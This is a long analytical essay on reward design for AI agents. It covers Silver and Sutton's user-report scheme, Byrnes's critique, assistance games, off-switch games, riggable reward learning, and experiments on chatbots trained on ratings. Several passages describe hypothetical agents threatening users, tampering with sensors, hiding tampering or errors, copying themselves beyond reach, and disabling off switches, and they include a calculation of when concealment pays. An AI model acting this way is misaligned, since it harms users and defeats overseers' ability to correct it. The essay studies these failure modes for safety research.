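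Silver and Sutton's reward function is a neural network that takes the whole interaction as input, so the reward could in principle depend on the threat as well as the good report that followed. Something similar already exists, since developers of language models write down principles and have another model turn them into a reward, as a commenter on Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) pointed out. This weakens one of Byrnes's recurring points, that a reward function is source code, not plain-language instructions.

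Byrnes answers that a learned model makes a poor target for a strong optimiser. An image that maximises the output of an image classifier looks like random static, unless the search also requires neighbouring pixels to be similar. He expects that a resourceful person paid to get high scores from a language model judge would learn to trick it, given years to practise. A penalty for straying from familiar behaviour would prevent this, but it would also prevent the novel plans that people want from such systems, and he expects developers to relax it.

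The argument seems right for a judge that never changes. In the two-level scheme, users would report bad outcomes after an assistant had tricked the network, and the network would learn from those reports. Whether the argument applies to a learned reward therefore depends on whether the reports keep correcting the network.

### Other readings of the scheme

Byrnes acknowledges that he is guessing what Silver and Sutton mean. He imagines that the reward function contains a second, smaller learning system, which adjusts the weights in response to two large buttons on the wall, one for good and one for bad.

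Silver and Sutton's footnote gives a reading in which the user's reports are the only real reward. Under that reading, the system would stop pursuing a signal that did not improve those reports, so the snake pit would no longer be the main problem. Byrnes's objection to feedback would still apply and would matter more.

If a separate procedure adjusts the weights, the system can still falsify the signals, as in the example with the flat slope. But it gains nothing by influencing the reports, so the developers would at least have trustworthy evidence that something was wrong. They could then replace a sensor or remove the system's access to it, which changing the weights cannot do.

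The argument would be much weaker if developers started with a language model and used the reward only to adjust it. Byrnes mostly exempts today's language models, because they get their behaviour largely by imitating human writing, and most humans are not ruthless. He regards apparent kindness in such a model as real evidence about its character. He thinks reinforcement learning has so far made these models slightly more ruthless. But Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from experience, so the exemption would apply less as developers carried out their programme more fully.

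### Why repair would stop working

Developers of reinforcement learning systems already work by trial and error. They train a system, and if they dislike what it does, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For instance, they could reward the boat that went in circles for passing points along the course. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", and he expects it to produce impressive and profitable systems for quite a while.

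He argues that it stops working once a system can foresee the correction. A system that expects its designers to change its reward would plan for that, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. It might behave well while the designers are watching and put a copy of itself somewhere they cannot reach.

A small calculation shows why the change could be sudden. Suppose honest work earns a system 10 points a month for two years, 240 in total. Tampering earns 100 points a month until somebody notices and changes the reward, after which the system earns nothing by its old standard. If people notice within two months, tampering earns at most 200, so honest work is the better plan. If the system can hide the tampering for three months, it earns 300, so tampering is better. A slight improvement in the system's ability to hide tampering is therefore enough to make it switch,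 and its earlier good behaviour would have given no warning.

The calculation assumes that the system looks two years ahead. A system that looked only a month ahead would tamper at once, and its designers would find out while they could still intervene. The calculation also assumes that the system judges the future by its present reward function. An agent accustomed to frequent reweighting might not resist a correction that left reward easy to earn, though it would have reason to steer people towards such corrections.

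One objection is that weaker systems will misbehave clumsily first, giving people time to fix the problem. In 2025 Byrnes answered that debugging would only suppress the warning signs, and people would believe they had solved the problem. In the FAQ he assumes for the sake of argument that people will see the bad behaviour in time, but denies that they would know how to fix it. Patching an exploit removes the opportunity but leaves the motive. As evidence he points out that researchers have had ruthless reinforcement learning systems to study for decades, and the problem is still unsolved. This is weak evidence, because a program that plays five-in-a-row has no concept of people, so nobody could have used it to find out which rewards make a system care about them.

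Goal misgeneralisation could also do harm before any correction arrived, because the reward corrects the learned value function only after the system has acted. This is usually soon enough. Byrnes assumes, as Silver and Sutton do, that the system never stops learning, so it learns from an unfamiliar situation the first time it meets one. He makes exceptions for situations that the system deliberately avoids and for actions that nobody can undo, such as escaping from the laboratory or rewriting its own reward function. People also sometimes change their own rewards to suit their present values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant.

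Byrnes adds that, in most designs, a part of the reward that has never been triggered doesn't affect the system's current goals. This bears on Silver's hopes for distress signals, because if an assistant's users have never been in distress, its value function contains nothing about distress. An assistant able to edit its own reward might then delete the distress part before it was ever triggered.

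### Replies from Sutton and from commenters

Sutton replied to the post on X, and on 25 April 2025 Byrnes added links to that reply and to his own response. Elsewhere, Sutton has mostly challenged the fear of AI in general. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he noted that the machines people fear don't exist yet and wondered whether people were projecting hostility onto them. Byrnes replied that Sutton's essay with Silver is full of reasoning about machines that don't exist yet. In September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference that the fear is "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". Some people may well benefit, but that doesn't affect whether a system could get good reports by making threats.

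Part of the disagreement may be about what to aim for. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event at which Sutton argued that giving advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. Someone who agrees may be less troubled by a system that people can no longer correct.

One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that companies will have to solve reward hacking (roughly, specification gaming) before their systems can become very capable. AlphaZero learned in games that offered nothing to exploit, the commenter said, but a system trained to do research might learn to write papers that look good and don't hold up. Its progress would then stall until someone fixed the reward, and the fix could also be used for safety.

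Byrnes replied that a button would be enough, with the owner pressing it to reward the system only when she is sure she won't regret it. If the task is to make a billion dollars, she can look at the bank account, wait, have someone check the books, and then press the button. She doesn't need to understand the business, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The commenter objected that waiting for human judgement would lose most of the value of automation, but under Byrnes's plan a person judges only the final result.

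Pressing the button is a kind of outcome report, so Byrnes accepts much of Silver and Sutton's case. He thinks delayed human judgements of results could train very capable systems, once algorithms can learn from rare rewards. He expects this to work until the system can seize the button. He would not rely on it for AI safety research, where experts disagree about which arguments are sound and a system could earn its reward by being persuasive. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

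Commercial pressure will probably lead companies to fix the kinds of gaming that customers notice before they pay, but it gives companies much less reason to fix a kind that appears only when the system can take control of the payment.

Another objection was that a young system cannot force anyone to do anything, so it would learn early from negative reports that pressuring users is a mistake. Byrnes answered that a chess program also learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one will still sacrifice the queen when this wins the game.

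### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, and his main evidence is people. In his account, the brain also learns by reinforcement, evolution supplied its reward function, and many people end up caring about one another. His claim that every option is bad therefore applies to the rewards researchers now know how to write, and he wants them to look for others. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

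He gives the example that punishing a system for lying is in practice the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, because the reward function responds only when someone catches the lie. Yet the first penalty seems sensible and the second foolish. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion post, uses the term "behaviorist" for rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Rewards based on steps, exam results and user reports are all of this kind. A system that learned from them could find that breaking rules unnoticed earns it more reward, and do so in more and more situations.

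The alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering to give his wife a cup of bubble tea if he lets it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. To build a machine like this, designers would have to recognise such thoughts in its internal activity and adjust the reward accordingly.

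They would also have to stop the machine from unlearning its compassion. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a detector for other people that keeps working when they are absent but learns only when they are physically present. Someone who gets away with cheating an absent friend would therefore not learn that absent friends don't matter.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers two rewards modelled on human instincts. Sympathy reward is pleasure at the thought that someone else is happy, and by itself it might lead a powerful system to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval reward is pleasure at the thought that others think well of you, which in people develops into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes is unsure whether such pride would survive in a system so powerful that it had no realistic chance of getting caught. He also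 worries that the system's sympathy might extend to teddy bears or fail to extend to people. He doesn't present these rewards as a finished plan.

A commenter on the companion post proposed making systems averse to risk instead. If x is what a system gains, its utility would be

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

where a larger α means more caution. Utility can never exceed 1, so a rebellion that succeeds with probability p and otherwise yields nothing is worth at most p, however great the prize. A sure payment is better if it exceeds −ln(1 − p)/α, which is 0.69/α for an even chance of success and 4.6/α for a 99 per cent chance. If success is certain, a large enough prize beats any fixed payment. The commenter claimed that this makes reward hacking trivial to prevent, but the payment would still have to be something that the system could not counterfeit.

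In reply to another comment, Byrnes said that tuning by trial and error has a place. Human drives vary in strength, and people do badly at either extreme, so he would not expect anyone to guess the right strengths for a machine without data. An outer level like Silver and Sutton's could help find them, but only within a family of reward functions that already had some good members. Finding such a family by blind search would take far too much computation. In the FAQ he cites an estimate of the computation that evolution used, which is about a quadrillion times what it takes to train GPT-5. He therefore wants theory first. The existing ideas he would include in the new field range from curiosity rewards to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave.

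## The case for treating user reports as evidence, not as the goal

An assistant that is rewarded for good reports has a reason to force its user to give them. It would have no such reason if its goal were to give the user what she wants and it used her reports only as evidence of what that is. A threatened user reports 10 out of 10 no matter what she wants, so the assistant learns nothing from her report, and the threat itself makes her worse off.

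### Uncertainty about the goal

Daniel Dewey described an agent of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that an ordinary reinforcement learner always has the goal of maximising expected reward, which is not a human goal. His alternative, a value learner, starts with a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score how well things have gone) and a probability for each. It revises the probabilities as it acts and observes, and takes the action with the highest value of

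Σₕ P(h | action) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

where h is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and U is one of the utility functions. As a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent scores each future with the probabilities that would hold if that future came about.

Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to two formulas for the satisfaction of the user who divides her energy between activity, a, and sleep, s: 0.6a + 0.8s, which gives sleep more weight, and 0.8a + 0.6s, which gives activity more weight. After a month with 9.70 of activity and 2.43 of sleep, she should report about 7.8 if she prefers sleep and about 9.2 if she prefers activity. If reports vary by about a point either way, an honest 7.8 raises the probability that she prefers sleep to 73 per cent. A 10 given under threat leaves that probability at 50 per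 cent, because she would say 10 whichever she preferred.

This protection depends on the assistant's model of how reports come about. If the assistant leaves the threat out of that model and treats the 10 as honest, it will conclude with 90 per cent confidence that she prefers activity.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, 2016) models the idea as a two-player game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching what the human does. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without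 a separate reward for either activity. Researchers now call these assistance games. In such a game, the robot treats a satisfaction report as one more human action from which to infer θ, and the report adds nothing to the reward by itself.

The same group's off-switch game (2017) shows why such a robot might let people stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she knows whether the plan is good, waiting is worth 6 on average, because she will switch the robot off only when the plan is bad.

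*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) restates the game with a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice. If p is the robot's probability that the plan is good and q is the probability that the human decides correctly, then acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1). When a good plan gains as much as a bad plan loses, as these values assume, waiting is better exactly when q is greater than p.

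### A stated reward as an observation

The robot can also learn from a reward function that somebody has written down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. If the robot then meets lava, which she never thought of, and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

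Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and to read it in the light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment. Write w̃ for the weights she wrote, w* for the weights that express what she really wants, and M̃ for the training environment. The likelihood is then

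P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the path that the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the robot's revised probabilities for what she wants:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

where φ̃ is the average of φ(ξ) and P(w*) is the robot's prior, its probabilities before it saw her reward. Z(w*) adds up exp(β w* · φ̃) over all the rewards she could have written. Without this division, a hypothesis that scored every path highly would gain probability merely for doing so.

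Alice's training map contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z, and if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, the robot's belief about that weight stays the same as its prior. Her reward gave lava no penalty, but she had no reason to include one for a map without lava.

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and crossing one saves 2 points of travel. A robot that maximises expected reward will cross, because the lava averages out at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty makes no difference. They use risk-averse planning instead. The robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior and chooses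 the path whose worst score under any of them is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w · φ(ξ)

Compared with a detour, the shortcut is worth either 12 or −8, so the robot takes the detour.

To judge the worst case, the robot has to compare each path with a baseline. If it scores each path alone, its choice can depend on where the designer happened to put the zero of each feature. Using the starting position as the baseline makes a very uncertain robot inclined to stay where it is. Comparing each path with the average features from training worked best in the experiments. It also helped to look for the worst weights separately at every step, because then no single sample of weights had to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

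In the experiments, simulated robots trained on a map of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, then moved to one with 5 per cent lava. Robots that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally. Another version tested reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed in training, but on the new map one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

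A harder version gave the robot no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer's reward used those numbers directly, the method worked about as well as before. When the reward instead used the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, every method did worse, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

The experiments had no human designers, and all the rewards were weighted sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer further questions would help. A cautious health assistant would have the same fault and might never try the surprising strategies that Silver and Sutton want to find with reinforcement learning.

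### Ratings and weights as observations

In the two-level scheme, the tuned weights can have the same role as Alice's reward. Suppose the users' reports led to w = 0.43 when the assistant could only send messages. Those reports are equally consistent with the hypothesis that the user wants high readings on her wristband and the hypothesis that she wants activity and sleep themselves. As long as the assistant could raise the readings only by helping her, both hypotheses would have led to the same weights, so w = 0.43 is not evidence for one over the other.

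Suppose the assistant can now set both readings to 100. Honest help is worth about 7 on either hypothesis. Falsification is worth 100 if she wants high readings and nothing if she wants what they measure. A risk-averse assistant will help her honestly, because its worst result is then about 7 rather than 0. An assistant that maximises expected value will falsify the readings if it thinks the probability that she wants high readings is above about 7 per cent. Uncertainty about what she wants therefore does not prevent gaming if the reward under the wrong hypothesis is large enough.

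Treating the weights as evidence partly answers Byrnes's snake pit, because the weights no longer define the goal. This works only if the system can distinguish activity from a reading of activity and gives some probability to the user wanting the activity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise concede that their method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

A satisfaction rating needs a likelihood too,

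P(report | θ, h)

where θ is what the user wants and h is everything that happened, including what the assistant did to get the report. As with Alice's reward, the circumstances limit what a rating can tell. A user who gives her assistant 9 after a month in good health has told it little about what she would want if she fell ill.

### When a system can steer what it learns

Dewey's agent scores each future with the utility functions that would be probable in that future. If its actions can affect which utility functions are probable, it has a reason to bring about a future in which its goal is easy to achieve. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this is a problem for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

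Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a general treatment. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions for every complete history of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the facts of the environment settle those probabilities and the agent's history only provides evidence about the facts. It is unriggable, a weaker condition, if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

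Σₕ P(h | π) E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π, at the start and from every later point. Otherwise it is riggable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so it earns 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that her parents agree but not which career they favor, the learning process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent reveals which one it is. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, because she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask.

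Suppose also that the child loses a point by asking her mother. She will still ask her, because she would then get 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor if she asked her father. Yet asking her father would have scored one point more under either reward function, 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

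An agent can also avoid learning. In a version on a small grid, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asks neither keeps an equal mix of the banker and doctor reward functions. The agent therefore went straight to the money without asking. This scored 4.9 by the mixed reward function but −0.1 by the doctor reward function, which was the correct one.

Some processes fall between the two and are unriggable but still influenceable. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the average reward function is unchanged.

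The main theorems connect these ideas:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough.
- An agent that behaves optimally under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty.
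- A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty.

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a fix. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can fill in the envelope itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, filling in the envelope does not help it.

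### How the two-level scheme measures up

Silver and Sutton's scheme will usually be riggable, because the weights depend on the reports and the reports depend on what the assistant has done. In the fitness example, the most the assistant can earn by honest help is about 7.1 at w = 0.43 and 10 at w = 1. If its reward is calculated with the weights at the end of the month, it can gain by persuading the user that short nights don't matter, without threatening her or tampering with a sensor. Her reports would then push w towards 1, and she would end up with all activity and no sleep, which by her original tastes is worth 6 rather than 10.

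The scheme would pass if the developers fixed the weights before the assistant started work, but then no report could correct them. It would also pass if the reports served only as evidence about something already settled, such as the user's tastes at the start of the month, and the assistant correctly accounted for its own influence on what she wrote. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading her. But this version could not adapt if her tastes changed for good reasons, unless the developers specified in advance which changes count.

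The envelope repair has its own difficulty here, because it requires knowing what the user would have reported without the assistant. Nobody observes those reports, and she would have no experience of the assistant's advice to report on.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This conflicts seriously with Silver and Sutton's position, which rests its hopes for safety on this kind of modification. Not every riggable scheme will necessarily go wrong, though. The definitions apply to how a system learns its reward, and a system that evaluated the future only by its present weights would have no incentive to steer how those weights change. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces systems that steer their users' reports.

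### The model of the user

Everything so far assumes a correct model of how the user's reports and actions depend on what she wants. Somebody has to supply that model, and small mistakes in it can matter. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

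The robot assumes that she simply does what is best for her shape, and doesn't consider that she may be trying to tell it something. If she places a block at the side, this was certain for the shape she wants and had a probability of one half for the other. Starting from a probability b for the right shape, the robot therefore arrives at

2b / (1 + b)

which is below one half whenever b is below one third. So if the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she cannot stop it. When she builds at the side, it adds a block on top, and when she builds on top, it adds one at the side.

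Lazarski and Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the user to choose actions for what they will convey. In the class of games they study, the user can then make any goal clear in one move, whatever the robot believed before. Others have worried that such a robot depends more on an accurate model of the user, who may not be trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot will still be more responsive to what people do, which gives people more control over it.

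Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a deeper problem. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is the planner that turns it into actions. We can observe only her behaviour, p(R), and any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who goes to bed at two in the morning may want sleep and be bad at getting it, or she may want to be tired and be good at making herself so. We could not tell which, even if we knew exactly how she behaves in every situation.

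For any policy a helper might follow, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives that policy a shortfall at least half the largest possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not the right one. Two of the simplest explanations, which fit any behaviour, are that she wants nothing and just acts that way, and that she wants to do exactly what she does and does it perfectly. A realistic account of her wants and biases is far more complicated. Every account (p, R) also has a reversed version, in which she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, and this takes hardly any more words to state.

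This argument also applies to reports, because reporting is behaviour. A user who writes 9 may be pleased, or she may be displeased and always write the opposite of what she feels. To rule out the second reading, we have to assume that people who write 9 are usually pleased. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation can establish them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what somebody else wants. They suggest building in a minimal set and learning the rest from data.

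That reply seems fair for the reversed user, a case nobody takes seriously, but it helps less with ordinary biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and affected it more for chocolate than for wine. A good model of satisfaction ratings would have to include the size of such effects, and whoever chose the model's assumptions could get them wrong.

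### When the system has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human's decision only while the human's chance of being right exceeds the robot's confidence in its plan. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan will act at once if the human is right 90 per cent of the time. As the robot learns, it tends to grow more confident and has less reason to wait, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result. The robot never disables its switch when the human is fully rational, but it must be uncertain to keep deferring to a fallible human.

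*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, as the game's inventors did, that if the robot has another way to learn what the human wants, it may prefer to disable the switch before it has finished learning, and decide what to do afterwards. Similarly, an assistant that could read years of its user's messages might have little use for her monthly report.

The switch is there for a system that is confident and wrong, like the robot with the blocks. A system that really has learned what the user wants no longer needs correcting, but one with a bad model of her will grow just as confident and will treat her attempts to stop it as mistakes. So the objection about deference depends mostly on the objection about the model.

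Some researchers would therefore not rely on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) values a working off switch for its own sake, by adding a reward term that is 1 while the switch works and 0 when it doesn't. This is meant to cover cases where maximising expected reward would fail, such as those in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the assistant see different things. The drawback is that such a system defers even when the human is wrong, and the 2025 paper proves that responding to human control and doing people good are logically independent.

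*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a system that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that nobody yet knows how to build such a system. It proposes a way to alter any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept changes. Either method could be added to a two-level scheme, and neither requires the system to be unsure what its user wants.

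### Assistance games at scale

For years the main practical objection to assistance games was that they took too much computation, because the robot has to plan over every goal the human might have and everything it might yet learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows the goal, but games with more than about twenty possible goals remained impractical to solve.

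In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, whoever places it. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts both the plan and the human's next actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead.

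With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's work from 245 actions to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper got 1.7, and the human expert got 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the first assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and they broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others.

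Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human to test how good such a model needs to be. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted people badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real participants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on only 18 recorded sessions with five people. This suggests that a usable model of the user may not need an impractical amount of data, although people placing blocks are much easier to predict than people judging their own health.

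During training, the program could compare each block with the true plan, but nobody has such a plan for a user's well-being. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, having one model play a user who wants a task done, and having another judge at the end whether the assistant has done it. An assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge also sees the task description, but it could still gain by fooling the judge.

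## Whether reporting outcomes avoids the errors of judging actions in advance

A doctor who rates a piece of health advice before anyone follows it has to predict what will happen to the patient and evaluate whether that would be good. She can be wrong about either. Someone who reports on the outcome afterwards only has to evaluate it, so outcome reports should remove errors of prediction but not errors of evaluation.

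### Prediction and evaluation

Let P(o | a) be the real probability that action a leads to outcome o, and B(o | a) the probability that the rater gives it. Let U(o) be how good the outcome really is for the user, and V(o) how good the rater thinks it is. The rater's advance judgement is the sum of B(o | a)V(o) over all outcomes, while the action's true value is the sum of P(o | a)U(o). The difference is

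Σₒ [B(o | a) − P(o | a)] V(o) + Σₒ P(o | a) [V(o) − U(o)]

The first sum is the prediction error and the second is the evaluation error. Outcome reports average to the sum of P(o | a)V(o), so they contain only the evaluation error. This assumes that the user can see which outcome occurred and that she evaluates it as she would have beforehand.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 to her, and buying a set without it is worth −1. A shop's chatbot makes her 90 per cent confident that a certain set has 8K, which it doesn't. She values the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 before delivery and at −1 afterwards.

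Prediction errors are most harmful when the system being rated can influence the prediction. A physiologist's mistaken beliefs about exercise change little while a fitness assistant is being trained. But the customer's forecast about the television comes mostly from the chatbot, so training on her forecasts rewards the chatbot for making her optimistic, even if the television is no better.

### Ratings before and after delivery

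Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a method introduced in 2025, postpones the rating until the user has seen a simulated outcome. Its developers tested it on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot usually had information about the products' features that the customer lacked. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing.

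The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop whose service it preferred. The developers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each chatbot. The simulated customer picked a shop either before learning what it had bought (immediate feedback) or after learning whether its purchase met its requirement (partial hindsight).

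The developers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored 1 if price didn't matter. If price mattered, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The developers rescaled satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5 to run from −1 to 1.

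As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose and utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B under two common training algorithms, PPO and DPO. In PPO, the chatbot produces new answers as it learns, while in DPO it learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
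| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

In the first row, customers gave an average rating of about 4.9 out of 5. Yet at least 71 per cent of them must have bought something without the feature they required, since no other result has negative utility. Partial hindsight made utility positive and brought it closer to the ratings. Full hindsight, in which customers also learned about the products they hadn't bought, aligned the two.

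Partial hindsight also worked when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. With PPO, utility was then 0.12, slightly lower than with the larger simulator. This can work because a chatbot with the information that a television lacks 8K can mislead the customer about it and still simulate the delivery correctly. Partial hindsight would protect the customer less if training also rewarded the simulator for pleasing her.

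The developers then recruited 200 people to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot questions, made a decision and rated the service. They rated the service again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product. The chatbots' answers had been generated in advance.

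Before the outcome, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 and the other 3.69. After it, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. People regretted 64 per cent of their purchases with the first chatbot and 23 per cent with the second, and their average utility was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second. Ratings therefore clearly distinguished the misleading chatbot from the honest one only after the outcome.

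Training on immediate feedback also made Llama-3-8B worse at unrelated tasks. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise invented statements, its accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent on question answering and from 58 to 51 per cent on summaries. The version trained with hindsight scored 58 and 60 per cent, only slightly better than the original model, so its main advantage was avoiding the decline.

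These results are strong evidence that reporting outcomes removes prediction errors, at least when the outcome is a fact that somebody can reveal. They provide little evidence about evaluation errors, because the experiments required almost no evaluation. Each customer, real or simulated, had a fixed requirement, and the outcome either met it or didn't. No customer used a television for a year and then found that a smaller one would have been better. Evaluating a month of health advice would be different, because no single fact shows whether the advice worked.

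### Outcomes the user cannot see

The customer in these experiments learned the truth from a source other than the chatbot's sales pitch, but users often have to judge from what they can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what a system has done. Their evaluator compares finished runs, so she reports on outcomes, but with incomplete information.

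In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the second installation then fails, the log doesn't mention it. The evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the second installation. If she thinks it probably never tried, she prefers this log to one with an error message, and training then teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

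Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value that the evaluator expects it to have, given what she sees. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ is how much the evaluator overestimates how good a run was, and E⁻ is how much she underestimates it. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average E⁺ is higher and it looks better to her. It shows overjustification if its average E⁻ is lower but it is actually worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan the next step.

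They prove that at least one of these problems is unavoidable when the evaluator's limited view makes the wrong policy look best. If the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to her but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

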